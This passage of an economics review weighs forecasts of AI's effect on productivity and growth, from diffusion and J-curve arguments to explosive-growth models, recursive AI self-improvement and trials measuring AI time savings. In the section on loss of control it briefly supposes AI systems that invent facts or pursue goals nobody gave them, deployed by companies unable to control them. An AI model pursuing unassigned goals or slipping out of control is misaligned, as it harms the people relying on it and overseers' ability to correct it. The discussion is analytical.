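The rest of the difference comes from the inputs. The table starts from Acemoglu's published calculation and changes one number at a time, keeping each earlier change. One column ends at Aghion and Bunel's main estimate. The other uses the OECD's assumptions for fast American adoption. Since the OECD calculates industry by industry, this column uses Arnon's economy-wide affected share of 40 percent.

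| TFP gain over ten years | Aghion and Bunel | OECD, fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| Affected share: 0.20 becomes 0.60 or 0.40 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Diffusion: 0.23 becomes 0.50 or 0.60 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Saving per task: 0.27 becomes 0.40 or 0.30 | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Labour share: 0.535 becomes 0.57 or 1 | 6.8% | 7.2% |

In both columns, the saving per task makes much less difference than the affected share or diffusion. These economists mostly agree with Acemoglu about how much AI helps someone who uses it on a suitable task, but disagree about how much work is suitable and how widely people will use AI for it.

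Aghion and Bunel's affected share is the weakest of their inputs. They cite two studies that rated individual tasks and found that AI could affect 18.5 and 19.9 percent of them, but they use 60 percent, from a study that rated the abilities each job requires. With an affected share of 20 percent, their formula would give 0.23 points a year, and with Arnon's 40 percent it would give 0.46. Their diffusion figure is easier to defend. It comes from the same research on computer vision that Acemoglu used, but assumes that computing costs keep falling at their recent rate of 22 percent a year, which would make AI worth using on half of the suitable tasks within ten years.

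After diffusion and the affected share, the largest change in the OECD column comes from how the saving is counted, not from AI's abilities. Acemoglu multiplies the saving by labour's share of costs, but Filippucci and colleagues count all of it as a gain in TFP. They reason that an employee who finishes a task sooner also frees the desk, computer and office space the task would have occupied. Over ten years this is reasonable for office work, because a growing firm can put these to use. But a firm with a long lease and no extra customers saves only the labour. If labour's share stayed at 0.535, the column would end at 3.9 percent, or about 0.4 points a year.

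### How fast institutions change

All of these estimates depend on diffusion, but none explains what determines its speed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer an explanation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had major effects. They distinguish between the invention of better AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Laboratories can release better models every few months, but hospitals, courts and banks change their procedures much more slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that slower process to set the pace of economic change, over decades.

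Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow partly because of safety. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it on hospital patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Experiences like this lead hospitals and regulators to demand trials in real conditions, and more capable AI doesn't make a trial on patients much shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying a technology from relying on it. Around 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

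The argument is most convincing for medicine, law, transport and other fields where mistakes are dangerous or someone must answer for them. It is weaker for programming, marketing or customer service, where a firm can try a new tool and drop it within days. AI could also take less time to adopt than electricity did because, unlike an electric motor, it can help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and help to train staff. Managers would still have to agree on who does what afterwards, and regulators would still have to approve the changes. The comparison with electricity therefore overstates the delay if most of it comes from technical work, but holds up better if most of it comes from agreement and approval.

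### How much two past cases can prove

Economists have detailed productivity figures for only a few earlier general-purpose technologies, and they tend to use that term for inventions that have already succeeded. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet. David and Wright, commenting on a similar, earlier list, doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

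The two best-documented cases are also little help in predicting when the gains will arrive. Aghion and Bunel say the gains from electricity came about thirty years after its invention. They date modern AI from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect its effects within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would put those effects in the early 2050s. The cases don't settle how long a boom lasts either. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, an article from an American technology think tank, describes waves of strong growth lasting 20 to 30 years, but the computer boom in the United States lasted only about ten.

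Experts misread that boom both before and after its peak. Early studies found information technology relatively unimportant, and economists recognised its role only after the investment boom of the late 1990s, according to Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007). Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh then projected productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year for the next decade. The rate up to 2012 was about a percentage point lower, according to Byrne and colleagues' figures.

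Historians can trace in some detail how the gains from electricity and computers arrived late and how users had to reorganise to get them. The two cases are therefore good evidence that both things can happen, but they are poor evidence for any particular estimate of the size of AI's gains. Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year assumes that AI will match the earlier technologies, so it can't be used as evidence that AI will match them.

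### Testing the claim that gains come later

Someone who attributes every disappointing productivity figure to a delay can never be proved wrong. David warned in 2000 that firms could waste resources on approaches that failed, and that better productivity was not guaranteed. Output dips in the same way whether a firm's redesign succeeds or fails, so a dip alone is not evidence that a rise will follow.

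The J-curve is easier to test than the general claim, because it attributes the dip to spending that can be detected. If it is right, firms that adopt AI should be putting many working hours into training and reorganisation, and those hours should be growing quickly while official productivity is weak. Their productivity should fall at first and later overtake that of similar firms that did not adopt AI. Investors should value AI equipment and software at well above its purchase price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest using this last prediction to test whether a technology is general-purpose, since they would not count it as one at a time when investment in it creates no substantial unrecorded assets.

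Unrecorded investment in AI must also be large enough to explain the slowdown in growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether it could explain why American GDP had grown more slowly since 2010 than before the financial crisis. They calculated that firms would have needed $107 billion of unrecorded investment in 2017, roughly three to four times their recorded spending on AI. They thought that ratio was plausible for 2017, but they did not think AI could explain much of the slowdown in earlier years, when firms were spending far less on it.

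Their method has also produced results that do not support the theory. When they applied it to research and development, on which firms have spent steadily for decades, they found almost no distortion in the official figures. When they applied it to the productivity slowdown after 2004, the slowdown became larger. Official annual TFP growth had fallen by 1.23 percentage points, but adding unrecorded investment in the 2018 draft increased the fall to 1.68 points, because more output had gone uncounted during the boom than after it.

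The method relies on share prices, so if investors are overpaying for AI companies, it will overestimate the value of those companies' procedures and skills. The theory also sets no date for the upturn, so its supporters need to supply one. A reasonable choice is 2034, because the OECD's adoption paths imply that between 30 and 60 percent of American firms will be using AI in their core business by then. If adoption reaches that level and firms' spending on reorganisation has levelled off, but productivity is still growing no faster than before, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

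## The case that AI will multiply economic growth

Economists who think AI could multiply growth assume that it will eventually do nearly all of the economy's work. Firms could then build AI workers as they now build machines, and the number of people would no longer limit output. Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs and the OECD all assume instead that AI will take over or speed up only part of the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain that this would matter so much because a country can get more factories and power stations by investing part of its output, but can't get more workers that way. If the trench firm has two drivers, a second excavator may double its output, but a third would stand idle. More equipment therefore brings smaller and smaller gains unless the workforce grows too. Electricity and computers did not remove this limit, which is the main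 reason Erdil and Besiroglu give for not treating them as a guide to AI.

The argument has three premises. The first is that AI gains general capability, meaning it can do most of the work people do without a person handling the parts it can't, and that with the help of robots it later does nearly all of that work. The second is that companies can make more of these AI workers for much less than the value of what the workers produce. The third is that people invest a large part of the extra output in still more AI workers and equipment.

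Something similar may have happened before. Until about 1900, extra output fed a larger population, which produced more and had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. Then birth rates fell in the richer countries, and extra output no longer led to more workers. AI would restore the link between output and the supply of labor. Erdil and Besiroglu find this history persuasive but acknowledge that the figures for early centuries may be unreliable and that other economists attribute more of the growth to institutions.

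### Growth when machines do all the work

If machines produce everything, including more machines, a simple formula gives the growth rate:

**growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation**

The saving rate is the share of output that people invest, and depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose machines do all the work in an economy that has capital worth 350 and produces 100 a year, about the same ratio as in the United States today. It invests 25, of which 17.5 replaces worn-out equipment. The remaining 7.5 adds about 2 percent to its capital, so output also grows by about 2 percent. If capital worth only 100 could produce the same output, only 5 of the 25 would replace worn-out equipment, and growth would be 20 percent.

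Full automation would therefore do little for growth if machines still cost as much relative to their output as they do now. The table shows how much this result depends on the other numbers.

| Capital relative to annual output | Saving rate | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 times | 25% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Equal | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Equal | 35% | 5% | 30% |
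| Equal | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 times | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2 times | 56% | 10% | 18% |

Erdil and Besiroglu approach the same question through the cost of an AI worker. In their model, AI workers can replace people, technology doesn't improve and depreciation is small enough to ignore. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if:

**cost of an AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000**

With a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is $15,000. They estimate that buying as much computation as a human brain performs would cost roughly the same amount at 2023 prices. This match is uncertain because estimates of the brain's computation vary widely. If the true figure were ten times higher, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. The estimate also leaves out robots, which cost around $100,000 each for jobs such as welding, and assumes that AI software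 becomes as efficient as the brain. But the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, and if that continued, computation would be 16 times cheaper after a decade.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to full automation. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and machines become able to do steadily more complex tasks. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take on 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2 percent a year. In two others, machines can do every task after 20 years or after five, a range based on a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Growth then settles at 18 percent a year, even though automation is the only way technology improves in the model. In a fourth scenario, a sudden wave of automation is followed by slow progress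 on the remaining tasks. Wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The 18 percent in the last row of the table assumes that capital is worth twice annual output, a tenth of it wears out each year, and people save 56 percent of what they produce. If they saved 25 percent, the same fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5 percent. Korinek and Suh derive the saving rate from the assumptions that people plan ahead and that capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, which makes saving very attractive. Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI could also raise saving by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot, or lower it if people expect to be rich soon and spend in advance. Some East Asian countries have saved 40 percent of their output, but 56 percent would be extraordinary.

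### Growth before automation is complete

The research group Epoch AI built a model of the economy in the period before AI can do every task. In *GATE* (2025), investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. The resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available to do them. Their work adds to output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

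Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year only when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected bottleneck tasks to hold growth back more. They then added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and people who lose their jobs never find other work. With all three obstacles, and with AI able to do 40 percent of tasks, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak.

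The model is much less useful for predicting when this will happen. Its standard settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Growth comes so early because AI investment in the model is $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. The model assumes that a single planner decides how much the whole world invests and, in the standard version, knows in advance how automation will unfold. Adding the first two obstacles still leaves investment at about 15 percent of world output.

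Potlogea and Ho suspect that the world is investing too little in AI, but accept that investors may see problems the model leaves out. The model does not limit the supply of training data, treat robots separately or include a delay while firms learn to use AI. Adding these features would slow growth. The model also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which would speed growth up.

### When AI speeds up research

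Building more AI workers multiplies output with existing technology. If AI can also do research, technology improves faster, and each unit of capital produces more. Economists usually describe the production of new ideas with an equation like this one, which Erdil and Besiroglu use:

**TFP growth = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of TFP)^φ**

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort adds to growth, and φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The long-run effect of research effort depends on λ divided by φ, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 at about 0.32 for the United States. At that value, permanently doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25 percent (2^0.32 = 1.25), after which the extra growth stops. To keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year, research effort has to grow by about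 3 percent a year, which becomes difficult when it requires more and more human researchers.

AI removes this difficulty if an economy can build researchers. Suppose it doubles all its machines and AI workers, including those in research. With the same technology, output doubles. The doubled research effort eventually adds another 25 percent, so output ends up 2.5 times as large. The next doubling then takes less time, and growth keeps speeding up even though ideas are getting harder to find. The argument holds as long as doubling the machines and AI workers would raise output at least 1.6 times with unchanged technology, since 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. If a shortage of land or some other resource kept the figure below 1.6, growth would slow instead.

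This second loop makes the case depend less on an extraordinary saving rate, because better technology raises output per unit of capital every year. When Korinek and Suh add automated research to their model, output becomes infinite shortly after the tenth year, a result economists call a singularity. This is not a literal forecast, and Korinek and Suh expect that scarce resources would eventually slow both production and research.

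The weak point is the assumption that AI research effort produces ideas as human effort does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes one way this assumption could fail. AI makes ambitious combinations of ideas easier, but it also helps competitors, so an invention earns money for less time before a rival replaces it. In the paper's model, firms become more ambitious as AI first takes over research tasks, but beyond a certain point they can turn to small, safe improvements. The paper also cites evidence that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, while the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5 percent, so a count of papers would overstate the gain in new ideas.

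### AI research on AI

The loop could be strongest in AI research itself, where each improvement produces better researchers for the next round. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this loop with the one in which extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, the economy reaches a singularity within six years if AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They find that bottleneck tasks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

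AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips or helping to build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip design and other chip technology, and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements about AI progress rather than economic growth. They also add little independent support, because they draw on mathematical work by two of the economists who wrote the paper with Davidson.

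Automating AI research would start an explosion only if AI's ability to find improvements grew faster than the difficulty of finding them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure which is growing faster. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if each one-point gain made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent. This feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, but it has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

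The 9 percent is a rough figure from reports of how much AI helps engineers. Cunningham and colleagues also collect data suggesting that AI research has better returns than research in general. Estimates of progress across the whole training process imply that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls 3.5-fold to tenfold each year, while staff and chips have roughly tripled each year. Together, these numbers imply a return of 1 to 2, compared with 0.32 for the whole economy. However, some estimates of progress are lower, and no public data show how much computing power AI companies use to run AI researchers.

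Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might not reach the wider economy. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the result, as in making software run faster, so it could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at managing a building site. It could also run out of things to improve. If training an AI model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total computing power needed. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts", and an AI company could have one while national productivity hardly changed.

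### Regulation, physical limits and loss of control

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. They report that the researcher Tom Davidson, in a 2021 review, estimated the probability at 30 percent under a similar condition. They reached their own estimate after weighing nine objections, each of which they think is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though together the nine leave plenty of room for doubt.

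Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, or forbid the use of AI in courts and hospitals without human supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because countries that relaxed them would gain a great deal of wealth and military power. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out the machines and blueprints anyway. That example is good evidence that a country cannot easily keep a technology from others, but weaker evidence about rules at home, where requiring a doctor or judge to approve each decision could slow growth for decades even without a ban on AI.

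Physical limits rule out explosive growth that lasts for generations, but probably not a short period of it. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5 percent of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if the economy used energy and land no more efficiently than it does today. At 30 percent a year, that would take less than 18 years.

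The time needed to build factories and power stations is a more immediate obstacle. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, with a peak of around 15 percent, so explosive growth would require the whole world to expand at twice that peak rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is possible if AI helps with the building, but no economy has done it.

People might also be unable to control AI well enough to use it widely. Companies might not trust AI systems that invent facts or pursue goals nobody gave them, and people might insist on making important decisions themselves. This would affect growth as if AI could not do those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that it could prevent explosive growth if people had to keep about a quarter of all tasks and other work could not easily make up for them, but they think so large a share is unlikely. Their analysis covers only the speed of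 growth. Companies might also deploy AI they could not control, and rapid growth could then leave people worse off.

Automation could also take a long time. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average about 12 percent a year, well below explosive growth but several times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, expect full automation within 30 to 40 years of AI's first large effects on the economy. They expect growth to be fastest near the end, when AI takes over the last bottleneck tasks.

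### The small effect of research by 2030

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 seem to contradict this. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. In the model, AI increases research effort only as much as it increases GDP, which is 32 percent in this scenario. The growth of ideas therefore rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. If research effort stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but most of the gain would take decades.

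The result is sound for the kind of research the model includes. In the model, new ideas make people more productive at everything they do, but don't make AI better, cheaper or able to do more tasks. Korinek and colleagues set AI's future abilities in advance in each scenario, so their assumptions already include any gains from AI improving itself, and the model does not count those gains as an effect of research. Korinek also co-wrote the paper that reaches a singularity within six years, so the two results reflect different assumptions more than a disagreement between economists.

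The size of the boost to research matters as much as the missing feedback. If cheap AI researchers multiplied research effort tenfold, TFP growth would, under the same equation, rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent a year at first. Growth would then slow as ideas became harder to find, and TFP would eventually be about twice as high as it would have been without the boost. For growth to stay explosive, research effort would have to keep multiplying, which again depends on whether AI can do nearly all the work of building more AI.

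## How much time AI saves on a task

All three groups of forecasters have to estimate how much time AI saves on a task, and the available estimates differ widely. In most trials that compare people working with and without AI, the tools cut the time by between a tenth and a little over a half, though they slowed one group of experienced programmers. Estimates drawn from people's conversations with Claude put the saving at 80 percent. On the logarithmic scale of the four-factor formula, that is a gain of 1.6, while field trials suggest 0.3, so the choice between them changes a forecast about fivefold.

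### Early trials in offices and software companies

Acemoglu's figure of 27 percent comes from two early studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and brief reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and evaluators gave their work higher marks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents who had the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. Novices improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly improved at all.

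*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports the experiment that Acemoglu left out. Programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, finished 56 percent faster. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The task was also more self-contained than most programming, in which new code has to fit into a large existing system.

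*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured how an AI assistant affected programmers' ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random selection of their programmers an assistant similar to Copilot. Across 4,867 programmers, those who used it completed 26 percent more tasks. The results varied between companies, and the combined figure has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. As in customer service, less experienced people gained more.

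A 26 percent rise in completed tasks is a smaller effect than a 26 percent saving of time. Someone who completes 26 percent more tasks in a week spends 21 percent less time on each, while a 26 percent time saving on each task would let them complete 35 percent more. The customer service agents' 14 percent rise in output corresponds to a time saving of 12 percent.

### Experienced programmers who became slower

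*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who already knew their work very well, having spent an average of five years on mature open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and change. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

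The tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* attributes the difference between this result and the Copilot trial's to the complexity of the tasks. That is plausible, but the programmers differed too. Someone with five years on a project often knows where a change belongs and what else it might break, so an AI suggestion saves them less thinking and still needs checking. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the programmers' experience with AI tools.

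The trial had 16 participants and used tools that programmers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how much time AI saves now. Its finding about self-reports is more relevant today. The programmers misjudged AI's effect on work they had just finished by about 40 percentage points, and were wrong even about whether it had helped. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them rely on the same kind of judgement.

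### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

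METR thinks AI saved more time than this. By late 2025 many programmers were using coding agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps without further instructions. A growing number refused to take part in the study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

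Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two, or 26 percent overall. If the programmer keeps those two out of a trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

The tasks that did enter the trial caused problems too. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Others worked on something else while an agent did a task, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR notes that only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing from the data, which limits the bias, but those missing probably include the heaviest users of AI.

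The pseudonymous blogger TFD tried to measure the bias using METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026). TFD estimated that AI saved 6 percent of the time across the whole sample, 12 percent on tasks where the programmers had predicted that it would save at least an hour, and 25 percent for the programmer who gained most. If half of all tasks and programmers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those that gained most in the data, the overall saving would be about 20 percent. TFD chose assumptions that favour large savings, but this kind of calculation cannot account for missing tasks unlike any in the data, such as the one that AI shortened from 20 hours to two.

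METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration" but that the trial's method has become unreliable. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay and a return to fixed tasks, which participants could not withhold from the study.

### Trials and surveys from 2026

Fixed-task experiments from 2026 have given mixed results. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), participants had 25 minutes for a programming assignment involving a database. The 62 who used AI completed more of every part than the 14 who did not, although many in both groups struggled to produce correct code. Because so few people worked without AI, the size of the difference is uncertain.

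*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026) describes a small test at a robotics company. Two developers attempted each of six tasks with an AI agent, and two attempted it without. On the first day, developers using the agent finished 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, compared with 9 of 12 for those working without it. On one 30-minute task, the developers working by hand took 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers using the agent ran out of time. The agent did help with documentation, where solutions written with it partly met the requirements and those written without it met none of them. The test is too small to establish an average, but it is a recent case of a capable tool slowing down specialists.

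Time saved on a first version can also be lost later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who used coding agents got more of the initial task right but understood the resulting code less well. When they had to extend the code, they did no better than people who had worked without agents, yet they preferred using agents. A trial that measures only the time until the first version works would therefore miss this later loss.

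People in experiments often finish some tasks 20 to 50 percent faster with AI, especially in customer support, research, writing and coding, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics report cited in *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), a note from the Canadian bank BMO.

People's own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a time saving of 67 percent. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

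There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

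### Estimates from conversations with Claude

Trials cover only a few kinds of work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covered many more by using transcripts of 100,000 conversations. For each, Claude estimated how long the work would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long it took the user with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and the average time saving was about 80 percent. The saving was only 20 percent for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, and about 95 percent for compiling information from reports. In one extreme case, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum planning that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI.

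Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks for which programmers had recorded their actual hours. Claude saw only the title and description of each task. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the programmers' own forecasts. (A correlation of 1 would mean that it had put the tasks in exactly the right order.) Claude is therefore nearly as good as a programmer at telling long tasks from short ones. But it also tended to overestimate how long tasks take, and overestimating the time a task takes without AI makes the estimated saving too large.

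The step from these savings to the whole economy uses the same method as the four-factor formula. By METR's account of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11 percent of the economy's work, weighted by pay. Anthropic assumes that everyone will use AI for all of that work within ten years:

**0.11 × 1.6 ≈ 0.18**

In Anthropic's calculation, labour productivity is about 18 percent higher after a decade, or 1.8 percentage points a year. Multiplying this by labour's share of income gives about 1.1 points of extra total factor productivity growth a year. The calculation assumes AI does not improve over the decade, and Anthropic presents it as an exploration of current use rather than a prediction.

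In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations and a million records from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Both datasets again gave an estimate of 1.8 points. Anthropic then multiplied the saving on each task by Claude's success rate on that task, because people gain little from work they can't use. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for conversations and 1.0 for business software. In conversations, Claude succeeded at 70 percent of tasks that required less than a high school education and 66 percent of college-level ones. In business software, its success rate fell from about 60 percent on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent on those that would take five hours or more.

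The estimate fell because Anthropic began counting failures, not because AI had become less useful. Anthropic also calculated that the gains would be 0.8 and 0.6 points if the tasks within each job depended heavily on one another, because the tasks AI does not speed up would then hold back the rest.

The revised figures are still fragile, because Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded and the total depends on which tasks Anthropic counts. Anthropic left out rarely used tasks, those that made up less than 0.02 percent of the million conversations in its sample. It chose that threshold because doing so reproduced the earlier result of 1.8 points. If it had included every task with at least 15 conversations, the unadjusted estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

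### Why the trials and the conversations disagree

The table shows the main results on one scale. The figure for conversations after failures assumes the saving shrinks by the same proportion as Anthropic's growth estimate, which falls from 1.8 to 1.2.

| Evidence | Time saved per task | Gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with ChatGPT (Noy and Zhang) | 40% | 0.51 |
| Customer service (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) | 12% | 0.13 |
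| Writing a web server with Copilot | 56% | 0.82 |
| Programmers at three companies (Cui and colleagues) | 21% | 0.23 |
| Experienced programmers, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | 19% more time | −0.17 |
| METR's second trial, returning programmers | 18% | 0.20 |
| METR's second trial, new recruits | 4% | 0.04 |
| METR's survey, median reported speed | 67% | 1.1 |
| Conversations with Claude | 80% | 1.6 |
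| Conversations with Claude, after failures | about 66% | 1.1 |

Checking accounts for some of the difference. A transcript doesn't include the time the user may later spend verifying the figures, correcting the draft or having a colleague review it. Suppose someone gives Claude three tasks that would each take 90 minutes by hand, or 270 minutes in all. Each conversation takes 18 minutes, for a total of 54 minutes and a saving of 80 percent. If one of the three answers is useless and the person does that task by hand, the total rises to 144 minutes and the saving falls to 47 percent. If checking each answer also takes 15 minutes, the total rises to 189 minutes and the saving falls to 30 percent. Anthropic's revision counts a failed task as saving nothing, but it leaves out the time lost on the failed attempt and the time people spend finding out which answers failed.

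People also tend to use AI when they expect it to help, so a sample of conversations contains mostly favourable cases. A worker may save 80 percent of the time on one memo by asking Claude to write it from notes, while AI may hardly help with other memos that depend on what the worker knows about a client. Anthropic applies the 80 percent saving to both kinds of memo. METR's second trial had the opposite problem, because participants kept the favourable cases out of it.

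Some of the work in the transcripts would not have been done without AI. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026), an economist at METR, describes spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would have taken eight hours by hand. Counting those eight hours as saved would double a working day's output, but this overstates the gain. Nobody would have spent eight hours a day on those reviews, so they must be worth much less than a day's work. Cunningham compares this to making a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota. The buyer of the Cadillac is better off, but by less than the old difference in price.

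METR (2026) shows with an example how much the choice of tasks matters. An engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours changing code, and each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight changes a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which suggests a productivity gain of 33 percent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which suggests a gain of 50 percent. The true gain in value normally lies between the two, and is 41 percent under METR's assumption about how the engineer values documents and code.

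The gap widens as AI gets faster. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives 67 percent for the old work, 200 percent for the new work and 124 percent for value. Estimates from conversations measure the saving on new work, so they become less reliable as AI makes more tasks quick enough to be worth trying.

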